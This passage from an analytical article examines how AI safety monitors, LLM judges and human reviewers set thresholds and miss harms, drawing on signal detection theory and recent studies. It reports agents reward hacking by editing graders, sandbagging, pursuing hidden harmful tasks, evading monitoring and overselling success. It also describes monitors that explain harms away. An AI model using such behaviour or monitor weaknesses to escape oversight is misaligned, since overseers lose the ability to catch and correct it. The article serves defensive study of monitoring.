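Another control changed a number that *should* affect the estimate, the share of failing patches. When the prompt gave this share as 10% instead of 50%, all four reviewers lowered their estimates, by 9 to 24 points. This suggests that they did process the figures in the prompt and responded sensibly to this one.

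Mistral often gave the printed threshold as its probability, and its answers changed when the threshold did. When the cost of a wrong approval rose from 10 to 20, the threshold fell to 1/21, and Mistral gave this new number in 18 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of the 40 matched cases in which the prompt showed the old threshold. Kudum and colleagues can't tell whether the model copied the number, drifted towards it, or decided to reject first and then produced a probability to match. The last possibility would be the worst for an operator, because the "probability" would restate the decision and contain no separate estimate. Varying the costs and the printed threshold separately might narrow this down, but in this experiment they always changed together.

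### What the distorted probabilities cost

Each issue has one good patch and one bad one. The 10:1 prompt sets a penalty of 10 for approving a bad patch and 1 for rejecting a good one, so rejecting both patches gives a penalty of 1 and approving both gives 10. Under this prompt, the reviewers' average penalties ranged from 1.37 to 3.74 per issue, so every reviewer would have done better by rejecting everything unread. GPT-5.5's penalty of 3.74 implies that it approved at least 27% of the bad patches.

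The reviewers mostly applied the rule correctly. Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 chose the action the rule prescribed for their own probability in 88 to 98% of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 74%. The probabilities themselves were the larger problem. To show this, Kudum and colleagues held the rule fixed. They used code to apply the 9.1% threshold to the probabilities each reviewer gave under the 10:1 prompt, and then to those it gave for the same patches under a prompt that weighted both kinds of error equally.

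| Loss per issue (rejecting everything = 1) | Reviewer's own decision | Code, with probabilities from the 10:1 prompt | Code, with probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Moving the threshold out of the model and into code changed little as long as the prompt still said that one kind of error was much worse than the other. Most of the reduction came from changing the prompt that produced the probabilities. A team that sets its threshold in code but leaves a paragraph in the prompt about how terrible a miss would be would therefore get little of that reduction.

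The results in the last column are still poor. With those probabilities, the code did better mainly because it approved so few patches, at most 2.25% of them. No reviewer beat the policy of rejecting every patch.

The Brier score measures how accurate the reviewers' probabilities were, regardless of what they decided. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower is better, and a reviewer that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The four reviewers scored between 0.232 and 0.262 under equal costs, and between 0.268 and 0.308 under 10:1 costs, all worse than the constant 50%. GPT-5.5 had the best score under equal costs, but its decisions had the highest cost at 10:1, so a reviewer's accuracy under one policy would have been a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

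### Keeping the costs in code

Kudum and colleagues also built a modular version. The reviewer reads the patch and reports only a probability of failure, r. Its prompt contains no costs, no threshold and no request for a decision. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acts as the monitor and gives the same patch a separate score, m. Code then combines the two:

logit(p) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(r) + β₂ × logit(m)

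Logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. The three β weights correct for a reviewer or monitor whose estimates are consistently too high or too extreme, and set how much each one's estimate counts. Kudum and colleagues fitted the weights on 160 issues from projects not used in the test. How bad each kind of error is affects only the final step, where it determines whether the code rejects the patch when p is at least 1/2 or when p is at least 1/11.

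When the two errors were penalized equally, this pipeline approved 58 to 68% of patches and lost between 0.69 and 0.85 per issue. Its average loss was 0.07 lower than with the reviewer's calibrated probability alone. But much of that gain came from adding a better model, since Gemini's score alone was more accurate than the estimates of three of the four reviewers. Comparing the modular pipeline with the single prompt that covers everything at once is a fairer test of separation. With equal penalties, the prompt's average loss was about 0.83 and the pipeline's was 0.79. Separation reduced the loss for DeepSeek but made almost no difference for the other three reviewers.

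At 10:1, the modular pipeline lost exactly 1 per issue with every reviewer, while the single prompt had lost up to 3.74. The pipeline did this by rejecting every patch. Approval at 10:1 requires odds of failure below 1 to 10. Half the test patches fail, so the odds start at even, and no patch had strong enough evidence to bring them down that far. The pipeline removed the distortion, but it also showed that none of these scores could support an approval at 10:1. The single prompt's plausible mixture of approvals and rejections had hidden this weakness.

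The zero is partly due to the share of failing patches in the test set. If only one patch in ten failed, the odds of failure would start at 1 to 9, and very slight evidence in a patch's favour would be enough to approve it.

A smaller experiment compared doing a calculation in code with leaving it to the prompted reviewer. The reviewers received a WARNING or CLEAR with a stated reliability of 55%, 80% or 95%. At 80%, a warning should multiply the odds of failure by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). Doing that multiplication in code gave more accurate probabilities in 11 of the 12 combinations of reviewer and reliability. DeepSeek and Mistral shifted their probabilities in opposite directions on the same warnings, so no single correction would have fixed both.

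### Rewording the rules

A monitor's prompt can leave out the consequences of errors, but it usually has to include the rules the monitor enforces, and any rule can be worded in many ways. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests how much the wording matters. Its judges are models that read a record of an agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers took records from two public benchmarks and rewrote the policy while leaving the records unchanged.

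Some of the rewrites kept the policy's meaning but rearranged sentences, substituted words of the same force ("is prohibited from" for "must not"), or moved the exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front. Three people all had to agree that a rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Another change deliberately turned the strict policy into a lenient one, for example by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations".

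The measure for the equivalent rewrites is the excess flip rate:

excess flip rate = share of verdicts that differ after a rewrite − share that differ between identical runs

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of equivalent rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% of them when the text was unchanged. Without subtracting that baseline, it would have looked like the least stable judge.

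| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

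An operator should want the flips in the last column. The lenient policy permits things that the strict one forbids, so the correct answer to "did the agent break the policy?" differs between the two, and a judge that never changed its verdict would be ignoring its instructions. Of the 516 flips across the five judges, 515 went in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe.

Moving an exception to the start of a policy doesn't change what the policy permits. If the move changes a verdict, two teams that enforce the same rules will get different safety records for the same agent, and an administrator who reorders a policy document will change the detector without knowing it. In one case, the agent had refused a plainly illegal request, and the judge's verdict changed when the exceptions came first, even though the exception was unrelated to the request.

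Weng and colleagues give 9.1% as the largest excess over noise from an equivalent rewrite, for DeepSeek-V3.2 after moving the exceptions. Their detailed results show a higher figure, 10.4%, for Gemini-3-Flash after rearranging sentences, but Gemini often returned malformed answers, so its figures are less reliable. They conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". This is too harsh given their own results, because for every judge, the change from strict to lenient flipped more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did in excess of noise. Still, someone looking at one flipped verdict could not tell which kind of change had caused it.

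The first four judges are small, cheap models of the kind that companies use for high-volume monitoring. GPT-5.6-sol is a larger frontier model, and equivalent rewrites flipped no more of its verdicts than identical reruns did. Weng and colleagues count 31% of its flips as unreasonable, meaning that they happened on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. This is weak evidence that wording affects the model. Half of the cases in the relevant sample were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning, so random flips would fall into that category roughly 30% of the time. Random flips on clear cases are still a fault, but running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict should reduce them. Repetition doesn't help if a judge's verdict depends on where the exceptions appear.

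This affects how to read the summary score that Weng and colleagues propose for their Judge Card, a short profile of a judge's stability. The score is 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of unreasonable flips), with a minimum of zero. GPT-5.6-sol gets 0.54, which counts as "fragile", and the entire deduction comes from the 31%. GPT-5.4-mini gets 0.70 despite having more excess flips. The researchers chose the weights by judgement and set the multiplier at 5 so that the worst judge would score near zero. The separate components are more useful than the total, but they too hold only for the policy that the researchers tested. Under a second policy, organised differently, GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips of the original four judges to the most.

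### What a monitor has to be told

An obvious objection to these results is that a monitor needs the policy to detect violations, so advice to withhold the policy seems to defeat the monitor's purpose.

The word "policy" covers several things here. One is the definition of a violation, which the monitor needs, such as "agents may delete branches on the user's own machine but not on the shared server". Another is how serious different errors are, such as "we would rather stop ten harmless deletions than miss a bad one". A third is the disposition, or what the system does about a flag, such as "a flag ends the session". A sentence belongs to the definition if someone would still need it to label a complete recording of what the agent did and what the user had authorised, with no doubt about either. The preference for ten wrong stops over one miss fails this test because it matters only to someone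 who is unsure.

Both prompts in Kudum and colleagues' main comparison pass this check. The prompts defined failure in the same words, as failing a fixed set of tests. Only the costs and the threshold differed, so the effect on the probabilities is not a reason to hide the definition.

Real policies are harder to separate into a definition of a violation and a threshold for how sure the judge has to be. The lenient version in Weng and colleagues' experiment combines both in the phrase "clear and significant violations". "Significant" describes how serious the act was, so it belongs in the definition, while "clear" sets a threshold for the judge's certainty. A monitor could instead estimate the probability of a minor violation and of a serious one, and code could apply a threshold to each. An organisation may also define violations broadly because misses are harmful, for instance by forbidding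 all deletions on a production server. This is legitimate because the broader rule changes the correct label, and everyone who labels a case can apply it.

Kudum and colleagues allow that a single prompt, instead of separate calls to separate models, might separate detection from the decision about how to respond if the model had to commit to a risk estimate before seeing the costs. They would test this the same way, by changing the policy while keeping the evidence fixed and comparing the resulting change with the variation between identical calls.

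### Asking for more caution

A prompt can also set a threshold without stating a number, by asking the model to be strict. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, studied how this affects LLM judges that compare two answers and either pick the better one or declare a tie. Dark current is the small signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. A judge's equivalent is a preference between two identical texts.

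On ordinary text, two models, each with a neutral and a strict prompt, expressed no preference in any of 102 comparisons of an answer with its exact copy. In a later run on the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b with the neutral prompt expressed a preference twice. A result of 0 in 102 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.9%, which would produce many false alarms over thousands of actions.

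Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical texts, but it picked a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty inputs and all 40 comparisons of two inputs containing only spaces. Pooling the three tests would give a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% on the first test and 100% on the other two. Monitors for agents will receive blank command outputs and truncated logs, so developers have reason to test those separately.

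When two answers differed in wording but were equally good, Qwen2.5-32B with its usual prompt expressed a preference in 26% of comparisons. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the share of small real differences that the model recognised also fell from 94% to 50%. The model rated the pairs it missed as ties. These results are consistent with the stricter prompt raising the model's threshold for expressing a preference.

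A strict prompt doesn't always act like a clean change of threshold, however. On the 102 benchmark tasks, each model also compared a better answer with a worse one 204 times under each prompt:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Tie | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

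With Qwen2.5-32B, both correct and wrong choices turned into ties, and one strict answer was invalid. With Qwen3.6-35B, ties increased, but so did wrong choices, by five. Raising a threshold cannot by itself turn a correct choice into a wrong one, though an increase of five may well be chance. Usami and colleagues don't claim to have separated a threshold effect from a loss of discrimination.

### Missed harms and under-scored harms

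A fixed threshold can also exaggerate or otherwise distort the differences between two monitors. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares models at detecting reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by editing the program that grades it. Each model gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 counts as a flag for all of them. GPT-5 Nano flags 35.3% of harmless items, compared with 2.2% and 3.5% for the stronger Gemini and Qwen models.

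This is partly because GPT-5 Nano gives high scores to harmless and harmful items alike, so a 50 from it is weaker evidence of harm than a 50 from the other models. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms. But GPT-5 Nano is also a weak detector. The area under its ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is only 0.817. If its scores follow the equal-width bell curves of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, and a detector with that d′ would catch only about 36% of the cheating at a 5% false positive rate.

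The text a monitor writes before giving its score can help locate the fault. The monitors in *Back to Basics* read whole runs in which an agent carried out a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The researchers had another model examine 1,200 cases the monitors had failed to flag, 200 from each of six monitors. In 621 of them, the monitor had missed the harmful action altogether, and in 34 it had noticed only part of a harm spread over several steps. In 273, it had described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation for it. In the remaining 272, it had identified the harm but still given a score below the threshold.

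So in 45% of the failures, the monitor had written down the evidence itself. A lower threshold is most likely to help with the 272 under-scored cases, though it would also raise more false alarms. It will help much less with the 621 cases where nothing suggests that the score was any higher than for a harmless run. These need a better detector, or more information for the present one. Counting all 1,200 failures as misses, or storing only the scores, would hide this difference. The proportions are rough, since a model sorted the failures and each monitor contributed the same number regardless of how many it had made.

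### One auditor, two uses

AI systems also read agents' logs after the work is over, when there is nothing left to block. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports a pilot study of such auditors. It started from a collection of agent logs that people had checked and labelled for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. When METR (2025) tested auditors on these logs, it found areas under the ROC curve of up to 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability. Hall and Thompson reran two of METR's original auditors and added three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's original prompt so that the results would be comparable, but two other models they tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task under that prompt.

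With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item on the pilot, reports a best result of about 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If both figures refer to the 5% setting, they imply a base rate of about 3.3%. At a base rate of 0.3%, the same auditor with the same threshold would raise about 17 false alarms for every catch.

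Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are not good enough where someone must find nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The same scores can be inadequate for one purpose and good for another because an estimate of frequency doesn't require anyone to know *which* flags are wrong. If the error rates are known, the base rate follows from the share of logs flagged:

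base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 8.1% of logs, the formula gives (8.1 − 5) / (98 − 5), an estimate that about 3.3% of the logs are harmful. This estimate needs no human review, but it depends on the error rates staying the same on the new logs. If the auditor flagged 4% of harmless logs instead of 5%, it would flag about 7.1% of all logs, and the formula would give 2.3%, which is nearly a third too low.

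That condition is doubtful for sandbagging. Researchers typically made the sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. An agent that underperformed without being told to might leave different traces. METR found that access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, which tends to show in the code. It also warned that the collection has few natural examples of bad behaviour and little variety among them.

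Hall and Thompson quote another warning from METR's staff, who had used AI to read more than a thousand transcripts after a security incident. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. This resembles the 273 failures in *Back to Basics* where a monitor described a harm and then explained it away, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

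### Test sets and real traffic

An even split of good and bad items, such as Kudum and colleagues used, works well for comparing two prompts on the same item, but it cannot predict what share of flags will be correct in deployment. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of them and severe cases of overselling success in around 2%. If a monitor catches 85% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones, 94% of its flags will be correct on a balanced test set, but only 26% will be correct when 2% of sessions are harmful.

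The harmful cases in a test set are also a problem, because before deployment developers usually have to create them artificially. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of harmful cases, depending on how the researchers had generated them.

Kudum and colleagues' reviewers also worked from a fixed text that showed 40 lines of code on either side of each change, and they could not open other files or run tests. A deployed reviewer with tools might gather such strong evidence that a line about the consequences of mistakes would hardly matter, or it might investigate less after reading that approvals were dangerous. In the second case, the policy would change the evidence as well as the estimate, and an experiment that holds the evidence fixed can't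 measure that effect.

The experiments also covered few models, and those models behaved differently. Weng and colleagues' judges, for instance, rarely flipped on the same cases. Four or five models that differ this much are a poor basis for predicting how another will behave. An operator can run the same check on the monitor actually in use, with a few hundred past cases, two versions of the policy text and a set of unchanged repeats. Kudum and colleagues ran 40 repeats per model and could not tell whether DeepSeek had responded to the costs at all, so an operator should run more.

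## Controlled experiments on people who receive alerts

When a system asks a person about a flagged action, the person is a second detector, with a threshold and a d′ of their own. The monitor chooses which actions the person sees, and the person decides which of them to stop. A harmful action is stopped only if both catch it:

recall of the whole system = monitor's recall × share of flagged harmful actions that the person stops

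Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to automatic alarms and the people who respond to them in cockpits, automated factories and power-plant control rooms. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold for the best detection and false alarm rates of the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and the person together. The joint result depends heavily on how the person responds to the alarms, so a designer can improve it a lot by adjusting the threshold to the person's workload.

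In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the monitor flags 50 harmful actions and 135 harmless ones at a threshold of 3, and 84 harmful actions and 2,273 harmless ones at a threshold of 2. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the flagged harmful actions when there are 185 flags to read, but only 50% when there are 2,357 to read in the same time. The stricter threshold then stops 45 harmful actions and the more lenient one stops 42. If the reviewer still recognised 60% at the lenient threshold, that threshold would stop more, about 50. The monitor's ROC curve isn't enough to determine which threshold stops more harmful actions, because that also depends on how much the reviewer's recognition rate falls as flags increase.

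### Matching the response to the alarm's reliability

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) tested how people respond to alarms that are often false. In the experiment, which also appeared as *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

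Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true and the person answers a quarter of them at random, three out of four real emergencies get no response. Under the cost rule, the person would answer every alarm or none, depending on how bad a miss is.

AI monitors can have much lower precision than Bliss's alarms. If people still matched their response rate to the precision when it was 8%, they would act on 8% of flags, and nine correct flags would lead to less than one stopped action on average. That figure is a rough extrapolation, since Bliss tested no precision below 25%. Bliss's alarms also had three levels of urgency, signaled by green, yellow or red lights and matching cockpit sounds. Urgency changed response rates only modestly, so a more urgent warning is unlikely to make up for a monitor that is usually wrong.

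### The same detector with two thresholds

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm system issues an alert, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing as long as it issues none. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, since they give no reason to doubt the system when it is silent, and misses should reduce only reliance.

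Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The rest had an alarm that was wrong in 32 of the 80 trials. For each of these students, the errors were either all false alarms or all misses, and the student knew beforehand which to expect.

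| Alarm | Errors in 80 trials | Student's d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

The two faulty alarms were equally good detectors, each with a d′ of 1.4 if we count half an error wherever an alarm made none, as Dixon and colleagues did for the students. The alarms differed only in threshold, but the students' own d′ was 2.61 with one and 2.04 with the other. Students with the false-alarm-prone alarm did reliably worse than students with no alarm.

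Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms were also slow to respond when it was right, taking 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 for students with the perfect alarm. They apparently checked the gauge first, but still treated 35% of the false alarms as real. Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds and overlooked only 5% of the failures their alarm missed.

False alarms also reduced reliance. The students did worse at the joystick task even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, which suggests that they were checking the gauge while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may break concentration, or that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to think the whole system is unreliable. The students' slow responses fit badly with a third possibility, that people check the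 gauge early so that they can judge the next alarm faster.

This doesn't show that a strict threshold is right for every system, because the groups were small and an alarm with 32 false alarms and no misses is an extreme case. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* reports an experiment on cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft. Pilots in it also complied less as false alerts became more common, but a system with four false alarms for every miss still improved their overall performance.

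### Alarms that state a likelihood

An alarm can also indicate how likely it is to be right. In an experiment published in 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while judging whether a display of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. Such likelihood alarms could improve performance on both tasks and help people divide their attention, without necessarily requiring more of it.

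The theory gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a reviewer can't tell the monitor's flags apart and responds to them at a rate equal to the monitor's precision, as most of Bliss's students did. At a threshold of 2, 3.6% of the 2,357 flags are harmful, so the reviewer acts on 84 of them at random and stops 3 harmful actions. Now suppose flags that score at least 3 get a separate label, and 27% of these are harmful, compared with 1.6% of the others. The reviewer still acts on 84 flags but stops 14 harmful actions, because most of those 84 now come from the group that contains most of the harmful actions.

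In practice the advantage has been less consistent. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey cite earlier research in which three-stage alarms beat ordinary alarms with a lenient threshold, because people responded to the stages differently and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. They also warn that with four stages, people may treat the lower two alike and the upper two alike. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, three levels of alert were no better than two. Two or three labels that differ a lot in precision are probably safer than a finely graded scale.

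### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers get an automatic alert when two aircraft are about to come too close. Investigators had partly blamed some collisions on controllers who no longer took these alerts seriously. To look for this "cry wolf" effect, Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined radar records of 495 alerts in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). They judged 45% of the alerts false, with rates from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or responded to them late. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), found no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close.

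Precision doesn't explain why the students and the controllers differed. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 44% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone system were false, almost the same proportion as for the controllers.

A likelier explanation is that controllers have their own view of the traffic. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, found the same in a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. When controllers responded to a potential conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. They gave no response to 62% of the conflict alerts at centres handling aircraft en route, and none of these cases led to an operational error. For someone already watching the radar, the alert is a backup, and ignoring it can be the right decision.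 (Both studies used data from five en-route centres, and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis, so they probably don't count as independent confirmation.)

Controllers are also trained professionals responsible for people's lives, while the students were working for a bonus. A comparison between a handful of centres could easily miss a moderate effect. Researchers did not assign false alert rates to centres at random, and a busy centre may have both more false alerts and more experienced staff.

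The two teams gave opposite advice. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert algorithms. Allendoerfer and colleagues urged the agency to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority. They estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning the alerts were valid under the system's rules but gave the controller no useful information. They worried that controllers would become desensitised, though their data did not show that this had happened. Alerts can be much less reliable than at the American centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false.

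People who approve an AI agent's commands are usually in a weaker position than the controllers. The agent works quickly and often out of sight, so they may not see a command until they are asked to approve it. They then have no earlier picture of the situation to compare it with, which makes them more like the students.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's monitor, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

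Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed. Adding a tester's check to auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. At their overall rate, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Commands that were hard for the monitor seem to have been hard for people too, and a second detector adds less the more its errors coincide with the first's. Sorkin and Woods allow for this in their model, where the person's evidence and the machine's are partly correlated.

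Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. People who watch for rare signals over long periods usually detect fewer as time passes. In most cases they also raise fewer false alarms, which means their threshold for responding has risen while their d′ has hardly changed. That may have happened here, but Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. It also doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to get past 50 prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers.

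The same gap affects the comparison with auto mode, because Anthropic gives no false positive rate for it in these sessions.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in an announcement that auto mode would become the default. People protecting their own files might read more carefully than testers with nothing to lose. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Outside the experiment, users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those commands are presumably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they think harder about a plan than about a single command, or just because more plans deserve rejection.

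These doubts affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Testers answered a stream of prompts about ordinary commands and one dangerous one, which is like receiving alerts from a monitor with its threshold set close to zero. Anthropic compared this with blocking the commands a monitor flags, but did not test asking people *only* about flagged commands. People might do much better at that, because a much larger share of the questions would concern real danger.

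### Analysts who were told "not malicious"

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, 2026), an October article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports that security analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had labeled them "safe" as when they worked without the label. The figure almost certainly comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft experiment with 167 outside security analysts.

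Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, of which 5 were malicious. One group of 52 analysts worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent. A third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the pool, so Bono created some by reversing a verdict and substituting a plausible justification. The table gives the share of emails that analysts called malicious.

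| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |

The "three times" comes from the third row. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, while analysts without AI missed 17% of the same kind of email, a ratio of 2.7. But the last row shows that the verdict also cut false alarms from 35% to 14%. From both rows, d′ is about 1.3 without the verdict and 1.2 with it. The verdict therefore made analysts barely worse at telling malicious emails from harmless ones, but it raised their threshold from about 0.4 to 1.1.

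Raising the threshold was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. They may have raised it too little, though. If the analysts without AI assumed that 20% of the emails were malicious, a drop to 5% would justify raising the threshold by about 1.2, but the actual increase was about 0.7. Earlier research had suggested that people shift their threshold in the direction of a yes-or-no aid's verdict, but by less than is optimal, and *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) set out to test this.

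A "malicious" verdict had little effect. The differences in the first two rows could easily be chance, so there is no sign that analysts were accepting the agent's accusations without question. But they still agreed with more than half of the false accusations.

Bono concludes that analysts should not see the emails that the agent judges harmless, which is how Microsoft's product already works. Hiding these emails accounted for most of the time saved in the experiment, and Bono argues that analysts add little on them because they tend to agree with the agent. This is true when the agent is nearly perfect, but analysts can add more when it misses more. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, analysts who see only its flags catch 88% of the malicious emails it flagged, or 70% of all malicious emails. Analysts who also read the rest would find 54% of what the agent missed, which raises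 the total by 11 percentage points to 81%, though they would have to read 25 emails instead of 5 and would raise more false alarms.

Some AI filters miss far more. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model decided which security alerts an analyst should see. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, reducing them from 32.7 a day to around 3. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which the evidence it received included an attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected had no alert left in the analysts' queue. An operator who let such a model close alerts without review would have far fewer to read but would miss those attacks.

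### Asking, blocking or logging

Blocking is usually better than asking when the monitor's confidence is fairly high and a wrong block only forces a retry. In the example, blocking at a threshold of 3 stops 50 harmful actions. If the system instead asked about every action that scores at least 2, a person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop 11. Even someone who caught half of the flagged harmful actions would stop only 42.

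Asking the user makes more sense when they have information the monitor lacks. For example, only the user can tell whether "clean up old branches" included the ones on the shared server. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted, so the result is weak evidence of how well people answer questions about their own intentions. Such questions should still be few, and they should show what the action would do and the monitor's rough estimate of how likely it is to be harmful. For irreversible actions, an operator may want a strict block and a human decision before anyone lifts it.

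The system should log weaker suspicions instead of asking someone about them. A needless question takes time to answer and may also make people less attentive to the next one. The threshold formula should count any such loss of attention as part of the harm from a false alarm, which raises the threshold for asking.

People who audit actions that the monitor has passed should not see its verdict. If they behave like the analysts in Bono's trial, they will find about 83 of every 100 missed attacks when the items are unlabeled, but only 54 when the items are labeled harmless. The lower count would lead the operator to underestimate how many attacks the monitor misses. An operator can measure how much the reviewers miss by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests in their queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, and can repeat the test whenever a new threshold changes the number of questions.

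## Alerting practice in software, security and hospitals

Network security teams, on-call engineers and hospitals have worked with automatic alerts for decades. They often change what happens after an alert without changing the detector, and anyone who has to do the same with an AI monitor can learn from their tools and mistakes.

### One signature, several actions

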